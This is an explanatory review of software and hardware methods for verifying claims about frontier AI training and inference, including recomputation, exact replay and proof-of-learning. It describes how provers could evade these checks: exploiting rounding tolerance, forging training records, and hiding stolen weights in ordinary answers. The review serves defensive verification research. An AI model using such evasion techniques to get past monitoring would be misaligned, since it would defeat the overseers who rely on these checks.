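# Software and hardware safeguards for verifying frontier AI systems and their use

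## What there is to verify, and the main views on how

AI verification means checking what the developer or operator of an AI system says about how they built it, which tests they ran on it, and what they use it for. The checker may be a regulator, a customer, an auditor or a rival government. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue that outsiders currently cannot reliably judge whether leading developers' safety and security claims are accurate, and that AI gets less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food supply chains. They propose four levels of assurance for audits and consider the top two not yet feasible, including the one at which an auditor could rule out serious deception.

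The problem is harder between states. A government that restrains its own AI work while a rival secretly carries on may be at a strategic disadvantage. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) therefore expect that states may refuse limits they would otherwise accept if they can't check each other's compliance. They borrow two terms from computer security that are now used throughout the field. The *prover* runs the AI system and makes a claim about it, and the *verifier* checks the claim. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verification for International AI Governance* that some treaties would require each state to be both at once.

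### Training, inference and the unit of account

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that a computer combines with an input to produce an output. A *training run* is the computation that produces these weights by passing data through the model and repeatedly adjusting the numbers. *Inference* is running a finished model to answer requests. Both consist mainly of multiplying and adding large tables of numbers, which developers do on *AI chips*, processors that perform many such operations in parallel. A *workload* is any computing job on these chips, and a declared workload is one that the prover has reported. People in the field use "compute" loosely for both the chips and the work they do.

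That work is measured in *FLOP*, each of which is one arithmetic operation. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to enforce AI agreements, notes that an agreement could set its threshold in total FLOP, which measures work done, or in FLOP per second, which measures capacity.

A model needs roughly two FLOP per active weight for each token (a word or piece of a word) it processes. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, uses a typical request of 6,000 tokens to a model with 100 billion active weights, which comes to about 1.2 × 10^15 FLOP. A 2023 US executive order, which President Trump revoked in 2025, required developers to report any system that took more than 10^26 operations to train. A training run at that threshold uses as much compute as about 83 billion such requests.

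### The claims at issue

Provers make, or might have to make, claims of roughly six kinds:

- How much compute went into a model. A rule might cap the training compute, or require disclosure above some number of FLOP.
- Which data and code the developer used. A rule might keep weapons data out of a training set, or require a particular safeguard in the training code.
- Which safety tests the developer ran, and with what result. States might want proof that a developer had measured whether a model helps people make weapons of mass destruction before releasing it widely.
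- Which model answered a request. A state with a promise of access to another state's best model needs to know that the answers really come from that model.
- What the operator used the system for, such as medicine, finance or military work.
- Where the chips are, which matters for export controls and for any count of a country's capacity.

Baker and colleagues observe that although most of these rules look different, checking them involves much of the same work. The verifier establishes which models, data and code the prover actually used, then runs the relevant tests on them. Training compute, for instance, can be calculated from the model's architecture and the amount of training data. They also warn that even perfect verification of a technical rule can fail to achieve the rule's purpose, because a model under the FLOP limit may still be dangerous.

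Most of the difficulty in verification comes from claims that something did not happen. A developer can show that it ran a certain safety test by producing the record of that test, but to show that it trained no model above a given limit, it has to account for everything its chips did and for any chips it might own in secret. Harack and colleagues judged in July 2025 that states could already verify an agreement to pool AI resources, but could not yet verify rules on what happens inside data centres. They expected five years of serious effort to make those rules verifiable, but to allow only limited verification for AI-enabled weapons.

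### Why the checks rest on computing

*Verification of Frontier AI*, a June 2025 brief by the UN Scientific Advisory Board, says that verifiers cannot yet use the most direct method, which is to examine a model's inner workings to find out what it can do and how its developers trained it. (Frontier AI means general-purpose models that match or exceed today's most advanced ones.) Interpretability, the study of those inner workings, does not yet let one party reliably verify them to another. The brief adds that even developers find many properties of their own models hard to verify directly.

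Later work has not overturned that judgement. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), researchers often cannot trace how a particular input leads to a particular output. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a November review, gives more specific reasons: researchers who find one mechanism behind a behaviour often cannot tell whether others contribute to it, the analysis scales poorly to large models and long outputs, and even a well-confirmed mechanism does not guarantee control over the behaviour.

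Verifiers would still need other checks even if interpretability improved. A verifier who completely understood one set of weights would not know whether the prover had a second set elsewhere. Baker and colleagues similarly object to testing only a company's public products, because those tests miss secret deployments and a dishonest operator might recognise the tester and behave well during the test.

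Computing gives the verifier something physical to hold on to. The UN board offers five arguments for it:

1. It is necessary. Frontier training takes enormous amounts of compute, and the brief puts the growth at a doubling about every six months over the preceding decade.
2. It is detectable, since large clusters of chips occupy buildings and are easier to monitor than data or algorithms.
3. It is excludable. Anyone can copy an algorithm, but a chip is in one place and its supplier can withhold it.
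4. It is quantifiable, in operations per second, memory or the number of connected devices.
5. It is concentrated. One company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) reports that high-end AI chips for data centres made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023. Rules on those chips would leave nearly all other electronics unaffected.

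These arguments are good, but they weaken over time. As algorithms improve, developers need less compute for the same capability, so a fixed FLOP limit becomes less effective each year. Baker and colleagues accept this and limit verification to overseeing the newest capabilities while defences against them catch up. Developers can also spread a training run over many smaller sites, or rent capacity in a country outside the agreement. The third argument also implies a risk, because states will fight over a resource that one can deny to another.

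The UN brief names four routes to verification: audits by people, software that keeps hard-to-falsify records, hardware that attests to its own activity, and protection for whistleblowers. It recommends starting with audit trails and self-reporting because advanced on-chip checks would take years to build and experts disagree about whether hardware checks between states are feasible, with views as pessimistic as "total impossibility".

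### Four things a verifier has to establish

In Baker and colleagues' scheme, organisations with large amounts of compute would first declare which chips they own and what they do with them, with technical protections for their secrets. The verifier then has four subgoals, each addressing a different way to cheat.

| Subgoal | What the verifier establishes | The cheating it guards against |
|---|---|---|
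| 1.A | The prover did the declared work as claimed | A false account of a training run |
| 1.B | The declared work has the required properties | An honest report of forbidden data, in the hope that nobody notices |
| 2.A | Known data centres do no undeclared work | A secret training run on registered chips |
| 2.B | There are no hidden data centres or large scattered stocks of chips | A secret training run on unregistered chips |

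If all four hold, the prover cannot have broken the rules using compute on a large scale, meaning thousands of high-end chips working for several months. The scheme does not cover smaller uses. This protects ordinary users from intrusion but leaves a gap, because Baker and colleagues admit that a frontier model may not need wide deployment to be dangerous.

The subgoals depend on one another. A safety test under 1.B is of little use unless 1.A has established that the tested model is the one in use. A prover who wants to cheat also needs to get past only one subgoal. If a regime catches violations with 96% probability at three subgoals and 20% at the fourth, a rational cheat will pick the fourth, and the regime as a whole will be about 20% effective. A very precise method for one subgoal can therefore add almost nothing to a regime that neglects another, which is partly why Baker and colleagues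 want up to six overlapping layers of evidence.

An earlier survey, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), divided the problem similarly. Its three verification goals were to locate the chips, to confirm that known chips are not carrying out a large training run, and to confirm that model evaluations are authentic. It concluded that most of the methods needed years of research, but that physical access, such as inspectors who count chips and install cameras, can often substitute for missing technology.

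### Commitments and random sampling

Nearly every proposal uses two simple tools. The first guards against a prover rewriting its records after learning which ones the verifier wants to see.

A hash function is a public procedure that turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length. The same file always gives the same string, but changing one character gives a completely different one. Nobody can feasibly work out the file from its string or find a second file with the same string. The prover can therefore hash each record as it creates it and send the verifier only the hash, which is called a *commitment*. The verifier learns nothing about the contents from the hash, but when it later demands a particular record, it can detect any change by hashing what the prover hands over and comparing the two hashes.

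*ReplayAudit* (2026), a scheme for customers who pay another company to train a model further on their behalf, gives the exact form. For each training step i the provider takes the record B_i, draws a random string ω_i of 256 bits, and publishes

c_i = BLAKE3(B_i ‖ ω_i),

where BLAKE3 is a standard hash function and ‖ means that one string follows the other. The random string matters because some records are easy to guess: without it, a curious verifier could hash likely guesses until one matched. Each commitment also links to its neighbours, which fixes the order of the steps.

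A prover can commit to a made-up record as easily as to a real one, and *ReplayAudit* states that a valid hash alone does not certify that the computation took place. The verifier still has to test the record's contents, usually by *recomputation*, which means rerunning part of the declared workload to check whether it gives the declared result.

Nobody can afford to rerun everything, so the verifier picks records at random. Let p be the share of records that are false. A single random record is honest with probability 1 − p, and k independent picks are all honest with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of catching at least one false record is therefore

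P = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

If one record in a thousand is false, the chance that 3,200 checks all miss is 0.999^3,200, or about 0.04, so the verifier catches the prover about 96% of the time. As long as there are far more records than checks, 3,200 checks work about as well for ten trillion records as for ten million, just as an opinion poll of a given size works about as well in a large country as in a small one. Detecting rarer false records takes proportionally more checks. Cankaya calculates that if one record in ten thousand is false, it takes 32,000 checks to catch the prover 96% of the time.

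The schemes mostly assume a *covert adversary*, a party that will cheat only if it expects not to be caught. A 96% chance of detection is probably enough to deter such a party. If it cheated in two separate rounds at that rate, it would have about one chance in 600 of escaping detection both times.

The formula also assumes that the verifier chooses its sample after the prover has committed, by a method the prover cannot predict, and that each check detects any false record it examines. If a check detects only half of the false records it examines, the 96% falls to about 80%.

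The picks must also be independent. Cankaya's 3,200 records come in 50 batches of 64, where a batch is a group of requests that the chips process together. If a prover packed its false records into whole batches, the verifier would effectively have only 50 picks, and its chance of success would drop to about 5%. Drawing each of the 3,200 records from a different batch would fix this.

A more fundamental limit is that sampling reliably detects false answers only when they make up a large enough share of the total. If ten answers in ten billion are false, 3,200 checks have about a three-in-a-million chance of finding one. Sampling therefore suits a limit on large training runs, where a violation takes up a lot of compute, but it is close to useless against one dangerous request. It also covers only work that the prover has recorded, so subgoals 2.A and 2.B need other methods.

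### The main views

Advocates of software checks want the prover to keep records of its computation and the verifier to either recompute a sample or accept a cryptographic proof instead. Cankaya, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that recomputation can verify inference because ordinary AI chips usually give bit-for-bit reproducible results if the prover logs a few facts about its set-up, so a mismatch points to a false claim rather than random noise.

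In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose building the checks into the hardware. They would seal each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that inspects the chip's traffic and can sign statements such as "this model took less than X FLOP to train". O'Gara and colleagues also favour hardware checks, because chips are physical and scarce while data and algorithms are easy to copy.

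In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose monitoring untrusted chips from outside, using network taps (devices that copy the data passing through a cable) on every line between a data centre and the outside world. The taps would commit to all the traffic by hashing it, and the design does not require any processor that both sides trust.

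In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, the chip designer NVIDIA opposes built-in controls that could disable a chip without its user's consent, arguing that they would give hackers and hostile states a single point of attack. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* cautions, based on the history of arms control, that any additional assurance may expose strategically valuable information, and that limiting this exposure leaves uncertainty.

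These approaches overlap. Cankaya has written on both software and outside monitoring, and Baker and colleagues class the sealed-enclosure design with network taps because its second processor sits next to the AI chip, not within it. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western researchers, instead divides the field into verification by oversight, by proof and by infrastructure, and treats the three as complementary.

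In practice, the main views differ over four standards. Coverage is the range of claims and subgoals a method can address, and in particular whether it can find work the prover never declared. Reliability is how often the method misses a violation or accuses an honest prover, including when a well-funded state is trying to defeat it. Secrecy is how well the method keeps the prover's models, data and plans from the verifier or a thief. Burden is how much money the method requires, how much it slows computing, and how many years it will take to be ready for use.

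## Checking a deployed model by recomputing its outputs

Advocates favour recomputation mainly because it works on the chips that data centres already own. Nobody has to design a new processor, wait years for it to be made, or persuade a rival state that it has no hidden flaws. In *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, Cankaya (2026) bases a plan for agreements between rival states on this advantage.

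### From request to comparison

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the serving software then picks one, usually with some randomness so that answers vary. The randomness comes from a pseudorandom generator, which expands a starting number, the *seed*, into a long stream of numbers that look random. Anyone who runs the generator with the same seed gets the same stream. vLLM, a popular program for serving models, draws a noise value from this stream for each candidate token, scales it by a setting called the temperature, adds it to the token's score and picks the token with the highest total. The same scores, temperature and seed therefore always produce the same token.

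A check then takes five steps:

1. The prover logs each request with its answer, the model that produced it, the settings, the seed, and the chips and software involved.
2. It commits to the log by sending the verifier a hash.
3. The verifier picks records at random.
4. The prover hands over those records, and the verifier runs the requests again under the logged conditions.
5. The verifier compares the new results with the logged ones.

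*EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial system that works much like this, built for AI agents that trade or settle disputes. The customer signs a request that fixes the software package, the type of chip, the driver version, the sampling rule and the seed. The operator runs the request and publishes an encrypted log, with a signed receipt that contains hashes of the request and the answer. Anyone may challenge the answer for a set period. If someone does, a committee reruns the request and votes on whether the two outputs match byte for byte. If fewer than two thirds of the votes confirm the answer, the operator loses money it put up as a deposit.

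The seed in the log is easy to overlook, but it leaves the prover almost no choice about what the answer should have been. Without it, the verifier could check only whether the model might plausibly have given an answer, and a model has a vast number of plausible answers to most questions.

Rerunning a request can also take less computing time than running it the first time. The original server had to produce the answer token by token, but the verifier already has the whole answer and can compute the scores at every position in a single pass through the model. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) reports a throughput gain of three to five times.

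The verifier may not trust the fast chips that rerun the computation. Cankaya's *A system overview* proposes pairing them with a small, simple device that the verifier does trust. The device gives the chips the inputs but withholds the prover's claimed output, and it compares the two outputs itself. A compromised chip can't fake a match without access to the claimed output, so it has to do the computation correctly.

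To find requests that the prover left out of the log, the verifier needs other tools, such as network taps.

### Why an honest rerun can differ

The last step, comparison, is hard because an honest prover and an honest verifier often get slightly different numbers. Computers store most numbers in *floating-point* form, with a fixed number of significant digits, and round after each operation, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the result.

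Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds from left to right, 100 + 0.4 = 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 = 100.8, which rounds to 101. AI chips work in binary and with different precision, but the order of addition can change their results too, and the scores for a single token depend on an enormous number of additions.

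Cankaya traces the order of addition to three main causes:

- The chip. The circuits that multiply tables of numbers add the products in groups, and the size of the group is fixed in silicon. NVIDIA's A100 chip adds eight products at a time to a running total, and other generations group them differently.
- The software. Small programs called kernels split each large multiplication into tiles and determine the order in which the chip adds up the partial results. A new version of the library may use different kernels.
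- The batch size. The number of requests in a batch changes the shape of the tables, which can lead the library to pick another kernel. The exact numbers behind one customer's answer can thus depend on how busy the server was.

Chips also use built-in approximations for functions such as exponentials and square roots, and these vary between generations.

A difference in the last digits usually doesn't change the text a model produces. But when the two highest-scoring tokens are almost tied, it can change which one is chosen, and the rest of the output then builds on a different word. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test by Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, which ran the same input through a large Qwen model 1,000 times. The software always chose the highest-scoring token, with no random sampling, but still produced 80 different outputs.

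A dishonest prover can therefore blame a mismatch on rounding. Some researchers work out how large a mismatch rounding can explain and accept mismatches up to that size, while others try to eliminate rounding differences.

### Accepting small differences

The main test in *DiFR* measures how badly the prover's token lost. The verifier computes its own score ℓ for each token and adds the same noise g, scaled by the temperature T, that the prover should have used. If v is the token that wins in the verifier's rerun and c is the token that the prover returned, the gap is

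δ = (ℓ_v + T·g_v) − (ℓ_c + T·g_c).

If the two tokens are the same, δ is zero. If the verifier's winner has a total of 9.31, rounding is a good explanation for a prover's token with 9.30, but not for one with 6.00. The verifier caps extreme gaps, averages the gaps over many tokens, and compares the average with what honest servers produce.

Karvonen and colleagues tried this on three open models with 8 to 30 billion parameters, collecting about a million tokens for each set-up. More than 98% of the tokens from honest servers matched exactly. They then deliberately introduced faults, such as storing the weights with only 4 bits each, which a provider might do secretly to save money. About 300 tokens were enough to detect that fault almost perfectly (an AUC above 0.999, where 1 is a perfect test). Subtler faults, such as lower precision in the model's working memory, took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens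 to detect, because a slightly altered model still produces the expected token more than 95% of the time.

The test was weaker when the verifier had to allow for several kinds of hardware that an honest prover might use. For the 30-billion-parameter model, the differences between A100 and H200 chips were large enough to hide the prover's use of a temperature of 1.1 instead of the promised 1.0. Combining the gaps differently recovered much of the lost power, as did matching the verifier's chips and software to the prover's.

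A verifier can also check the model's internal numbers, which differ measurably even when the chosen token is the same. *TOPLOC*, a scheme from 2025, stores a 258-byte fingerprint of these numbers for every 32 tokens. Karvonen and colleagues compress the numbers with a random projection that both sides can reproduce, which takes 25–75% less data than earlier methods and detects 4-bit weights after two tokens. But these fingerprints show only that the model could have processed the text, not that it wrote it. A prover could write any text, run it through the right model and submit a perfect fingerprint. The token test detects this, so the two checks work best together.

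In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) use the token test to detect theft by a compromised server that hides a model's weights in ordinary-looking answers. On the same 30-billion-parameter model, their detector cut the information an intruder could hide by more than 99.5%. They estimate that this would lengthen a theft from about a day to more than 200 days.

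Neither test specifies how to handle weak evidence that builds up slowly. An alarm that goes off at the first mismatched token is no use, because honest servers produce mismatches too. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) measured how often this happens on four models in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*. Only 0.40% to 1.75% of tokens from honest servers failed to match, but 41% to 87% of complete responses contained at least one mismatch.

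Their solution works like a series of bets. The monitor starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies it after each response by

1 + λ(A − q),

where A is 1 if the response contains a suspiciously wide mismatch and 0 if it doesn't, q is a cautious estimate of how often honest responses contain one, and λ is the size of the bet. Say that q is 10% and λ is 5. A suspicious response then multiplies the stake by 5.5, and any other response halves it. On honest traffic these effects cancel out on average (0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1), and a stake of 1 in a fair game has at most a 1-in-200 chance of ever reaching 200. If a tampered server triggers the suspicious event half the time, the stake typically passes 200 after about 11 responses.

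The monitor runs seven such bets with different definitions of "suspiciously wide", averages their stakes, and raises an alarm when the average reaches 200. The chance of a false alarm stays below 1% however long the monitor runs, even allowing for an unlucky estimate of q. That suits a treaty or a long contract, where the verifier would be checking for years.

In the experiments, the monitor caught every simulated attack by a server that did not know the seed, after a median of 6 to 14 responses, and never flagged an honest server. When Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues turned Rinberg and colleagues' rule into an alarm that goes off at the first "dangerous" token, it missed all of those attacks and flagged every honest stream. Rinberg and colleagues had not specified how to combine evidence over time, so this result is stronger evidence against the simple alarm than against their method. Servers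 that knew the seed were harder to catch, and on one model the new monitor missed all of them. The 1% guarantee holds only while the prompts, the model and the software stay similar to those used for calibration, so the verifier may have to recalibrate after an update.

### What the tolerance leaves unchecked

A dishonest prover can exploit any difference between the reported and recomputed outputs that the verifier tolerates. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration*, presented at ICML in 2026, therefore evaluates the method by how much bandwidth these differences leave for sending out the results of undeclared work. The better a permitted computation predicts each token, the less bandwidth remains.

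The honest mismatch rates give an idea of the size. If a share p of tokens may differ, and each has one plausible alternative, the pattern of mismatches can carry at most

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits per token. At a mismatch rate of 1.3% this comes to 0.1 bit. The four models that Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues measured would give between about 0.04 and 0.13 bits.

A tenth of a bit per token is tiny for one conversation, but a large operator produces a great many tokens. With 200,000 chips that each generate 2,000 tokens a second, the residue is

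200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits per second,

or 40 Mbit/s, which adds up to roughly 430 gigabytes a day. Rinberg and colleagues' estimate of 200 days assumes a service that sends out about one model's worth of data each day. A fleet of this size sends out far more, so the same small percentage amounts to much more data.

The formula assumes a verifier who only counts mismatches. A verifier who also measures the size of each mismatch can do better, but how much better depends on the model. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues caught all the simulated attacks on one model at 0.026 bits per token, but none on another at 0.030 bits per token within 250 responses. They conclude that limiting leakage to such low rates may slow the theft of a whole model but does not protect small secrets. At 0.03 bits per token, the same fleet would still leave 12 Mbit/s unexplained.

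How much hidden capacity is acceptable depends on the agreement. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training*, a post on the Alignment Forum, considers a limit on training that states would enforce by checking that chips do only inference. Its author would trust recomputation alone to slow training substantially only if it cut hidden capacity below 0.01%, a fiftieth of the figure Rinberg and colleagues reached, and knew of no prototype that had done so. For physical leaks, such as radio signals or fluctuations in the power supply, Cankaya's *A system overview* treats a limit below kilobits per second as a realistic goal. Accepting approximate matches would leave room for forty megabits per second, tens of thousands of times more, so shielding the building as well would achieve little.

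### Making the results match exactly

The alternative is to remove the differences, so that a single wrong bit counts as a failure. One way is to rewrite the kernels to be *batch-invariant*, meaning that they add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. Thinking Machines Lab published a set of these kernels in September 2025 that reduced throughput by about 20%. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, then built its own for its V4 models and reported in April 2026 that they added very little overhead.

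Alves and colleagues report a similarly small slowdown. Their kernels run at 95–98% of the speed of NVIDIA's standard library, although that compares individual operations, not a whole service. They put 1,000 prompts through two separate machines with H100 chips, and the hashes of the prompts, scores and tokens all matched across 10,000 runs. None matched between an H100 and an older A100, so their system requires everyone who checks an answer to use the same type of chip as the operator. During testing, they also traced some mismatches to faulty memory, which an exact test can't distinguish from cheating, and dealt with them by switching on error correction.

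Cankaya instead leaves the prover's software unchanged. If rounding follows fixed rules, the verifier only needs to know five conditions under which the prover ran the model: the type of chip, the exact weights, the way the operator split the model across chips, the software versions, and the batch size at each step. The first four rarely change while a service is running. Recording the batch size adds one whole number per step.

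To test this, Cankaya ran unmodified vLLM and Hugging Face Transformers, another common program, on rented NVIDIA chips. The AI models came from the Mistral, Qwen, Kimi, DeepSeek and GLM families, in 4-bit to 16-bit number formats, mostly with inputs of about 10,000 tokens. Repeated runs under the same conditions gave identical results down to the last bit, with one kind of exception. In a comparison of seven chip models, all ten runs on each chip model gave the same result. The H100 and H200, which share a design, also matched each other. The number of other customers' requests in the batch affected the results, but their content never did.

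The exception was *atomic* addition, in which many parts of a chip add to the same total in the order they finish. That order depends on memory delays and other unrecorded conditions, so it cannot be reproduced from a log. Cankaya found atomic additions only in certain kernels for models with compressed integer weights. A version of Qwen3 8B gave repeatable results with one kernel and unrepeatable results with another, which suggests that an agreement could simply require the prover to avoid kernels that use atomic addition.

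The verifier may not have the same type of chip as the prover, and rerunning the work on another type reintroduces noise. When Cankaya recomputed A100 results on an H100, a false claim about the number format produced a difference more than 20 times the background difference between the chips, but a false claim about the batch size could not be distinguished from that background.

Cankaya therefore wrote a program that imitates the chips' arithmetic on ordinary processors, including every rounding step. To imitate one exponential function, Cankaya fed the chip every possible 32-bit input and saved the answers in a 4-gigabyte table. The program reproduced the results of the main building blocks of Qwen3-4B, a small model, for several generations of chip. In one test of the model's attention block, all 71 million intermediate values matched the chip's. The program also reproduced a complete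 pass through the model on the A100, for inputs of 32 and 250 tokens. The one remaining failure was on the H100 with very short inputs, where NVIDIA's library sometimes uses a proprietary kernel whose order of addition Cankaya had not worked out.

Checking for an exact match also lets the verifier use rounding differences as evidence. A prover that slipped undeclared requests into a batch would change the batch size, which could alter the last digits of the declared answers and reveal the extra requests. Batch-invariant kernels remove this evidence, so Cankaya suggests that an agreement might require the prover to use kernels that are sensitive to whatever the verifier wants to check. The evidence would still have gaps, because for inputs longer than about 4,000 tokens, the batch size no longer affected the numbers the model computed while reading the prompt, though it still affected those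 it computed while writing its answer.

Imitating a chip in software is slow, but sampling keeps the work small. Cankaya estimates that the arithmetic alone for a day's check of 3,200 typical requests would occupy about three server processors. Checking ten times as many requests, each 100,000 tokens long, would take about 275. Imitating the rounding, Cankaya adds, probably multiplies both numbers by at least ten, to 30 and 2,750. Both are still small compared with a fleet of 200,000 AI chips, although the higher one exceeds the paper's summary of "tens to hundreds" of processors.

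No one has yet shown that the method works on the largest systems. Cankaya tested only NVIDIA chips, and the imitation program handles models that use all their weights for every token, whereas most leading models use only some of them. Large models of the second type did give repeatable results on real chips, and Cankaya found no operation in the code of one of them that the program lacks, so the method seems likely to extend to them.

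### Keeping up with software updates

A commenter on *A system overview* objected that bit-exact replay is much harder for the prover than Cankaya admits. Every component has to be reproducible at once, including the mathematical libraries, the compiler, the communication between chips and every custom kernel. Much of the software belongs to vendors who don't publish their code, and any update can silently change the numerical results. An operator would have to either freeze its software or keep retesting it, and the commenter expected this burden to push serious work onto unmonitored chips.

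Cankaya replied that reproducible results are normal for inference under the same conditions, and that anyone can confirm this by running a model twice. Developers also have reason to want reproducibility, because unpredictable arithmetic makes training less stable. The verifier needs to know little more of vendors' secrets than the order of addition. The commenter then conceded the point for inference.

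The concession seems right, but updates do change the numbers. Cankaya found that moving from version 11.8 to 12.1 of CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform, shifted a model's internal values by 1–5%, while moving from 12.8 to 12.9 made no difference on the A100. Hatta (2026), in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft*, notes that the developers of PyTorch, the framework beneath most of these programs, likewise describe training as repeatable only on a given platform and release. Nobody has to freeze their software, however, because the verifier doesn't need the new version to agree with the old one. It needs to keep a copy of the old one for as long as it may want to challenge the records. If a developer updates its service often, this means a large archive of old software. The verifier also has to do new work on the imitation program for each generation of chips.

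The commenter did not concede the point for training, where each step starts from the previous step's result and atomic additions are more common.

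## Checking a training run by repeating parts of it

Each training step builds on the last, so a verifier who wants to repeat part of a run needs the weights from the point where that part begins. During a large run, developers routinely save *checkpoints*, which are copies of all the weights at a given moment. A verifier who has two neighbouring checkpoints can repeat just the training between them.

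### How a segment check works

In one training step, the software takes a batch of data and measures the *loss*, which is how badly the model predicts that data. It then calculates the *gradient*, which shows how the loss would change with each weight, and moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. In the simplest version,

W_t = W_{t−1} − η · ∇L(W_{t−1}, B_t),

where W_t is the set of weights after step t, B_t is the batch, ∇L is the gradient and η is the learning rate, which controls the size of the move. Anyone who has the old weights, the batch and the settings can calculate the new weights. A check takes five steps:

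1. The prover saves checkpoints at regular intervals. The training between two checkpoints is a *segment*.
2. It sends the verifier hashes of the checkpoints, the data, the order of the data, the training code, the settings and the random seeds.
3. The verifier picks segments at random.
4. The prover loads the checkpoint from the start of each chosen segment, with that segment's data and code, onto a cluster of chips that both sides trust. The cluster has no connection to the outside, so that the prover's secrets stay in. The verifier confirms that everything matches the hashes.
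5. The cluster repeats the segment and compares the weights it arrives at with the prover's next checkpoint.

Rounding may cause an honest repetition to end at slightly different weights, so early schemes accept any result within a set distance of the prover's checkpoint.

Suppose a run has 10,000 segments and the prover falsified 100 of them. The chance that 300 random checks all miss is 0.99^300, or about 5%, so the verifier catches the prover about 95% of the time. If the prover falsified only one segment, the same 300 checks find it just 3% of the time.

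### How the method developed

The method began as a way to settle ownership disputes. In *Proof-of-Learning*, Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) wanted to let developers prove that they had trained a model that someone else had stolen. The thief would have the finished weights but not the developer's record of the whole training run. Jia and colleagues argued that reconstructing a believable record from the weights would take at least as much work as training, so a thief would gain nothing by trying.

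Their verifier repeated the segments in which the weights changed most, rather than a random selection, because honest training tends to move in small steps and a forged history often contains a jump. It also checked the starting weights. Random weights had to pass a statistical test, and weights taken from an earlier model had to come with that model's own training record. Without these checks, a thief could train a stolen model for a few more steps and claim that the stolen weights were a random start.

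Other researchers soon showed that false records could pass the checks in early schemes of this kind. People who wanted to use the method for a harder purpose then repaired the schemes.

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed using it to enforce rules on large training runs, including rules between states. (Chinchilla was a language model that DeepMind trained in 2022.) A government that breaks such a rule is a more capable forger than a thief. It carried out the real run, so it has the true record to work from, and it may be willing to spend more on the forgery than it spent on training. Making forgery as expensive as training is therefore not enough. Shavit defined the problem of proving that a *training transcript* (the settings, data and checkpoints) is the original one, and left it open, but suggested three defences:

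- The prover commits to the data and settings before training starts, when it cannot yet know which weights they will produce.
- The starting weights come from a public random generator and a short seed. This stops a prover from reporting one long run as several short ones, each "starting" where the last one ended.
- The verifier keeps some of its tests secret, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does.

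Shavit also wanted to tie the transcripts to particular chips. At random moments, software built into each chip would save a hash of the piece of the model in its memory. Inspectors would later visit a random sample of chips, and the prover would have to produce a transcript that accounted for every hash they found.

The number of visits needed depends on how many chips a violation uses. A prover that exceeds a limit by 1.27 × 10^26 FLOP and spreads the extra work over a year needs about 4,000 H100 chips running at full speed, or 4% of a stock of 100,000. If each chip saves a hash every ten days on average, 95% of the chips will have saved at least one within a month. Each visit then has about a 3.8% chance of finding evidence, and 60 visits over the year give a 90% chance of finding it at least once. An excess the size of GPT-3's training run, about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, needs only ten chips,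 and finding one of those would take about 24,300 visits a year. For runs of about 10^25 FLOP and a world stock of 10 million chips, Shavit estimated that 232 inspectors would be enough, slightly fewer than the IAEA had.

AI chips also do other work, such as climate modelling, and Shavit knew of no straightforward way for a chip to detect which kind of job it was running. Until someone finds one, some chips have to be exempt, and the plan's guarantee covers only the chips that the prover allows the verifier to monitor.

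#### Testing the data

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, worked on the transcript problem itself. Some forgeries rely on invented data that pushes the weights in a chosen direction. To prevent this, they derive the random seed from the data:

s = H(H(d₁) ‖ H(d₂) ‖ … ‖ H(d_a) ‖ r),

where H is a hash function, d₁ to d_a are the items of data, and r is a random number that lets the prover do several runs on the same data. The seed determines both the starting weights and the order of the data. To invent an item that pushes the weights the right way, a forger has to know what the weights will be when the run reaches it. But those weights depend on the seed, and any change to the data changes the seed.

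Their second tool is a test cheap enough to use on every segment. A model predicts text it has just trained on slightly better than similar text it has never seen, and the advantage fades as training continues. For an item d and weights W, they define memorisation as

M(d, W) = (average loss on unseen data) − (loss on d).

If the record is true, M should jump at the checkpoint right after the segment that contained d. Testing 1% of the data in each segment adds about 1.3% to the compute of the original run. The verifier then repeats only the segments that look suspicious, and measures the mismatch relative to how far the weights moved:

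e = ‖W′ − W_i‖ / ½(‖W′ − W_{i−1}‖ + ‖W_i − W_{i−1}‖).

Here W_{i−1} and W_i are the prover's two checkpoints, W′ is the verifier's result, and ‖ ‖ is the distance between two sets of weights. An e of 0.01 means the two results differ by about 1% of the distance the weights travelled.

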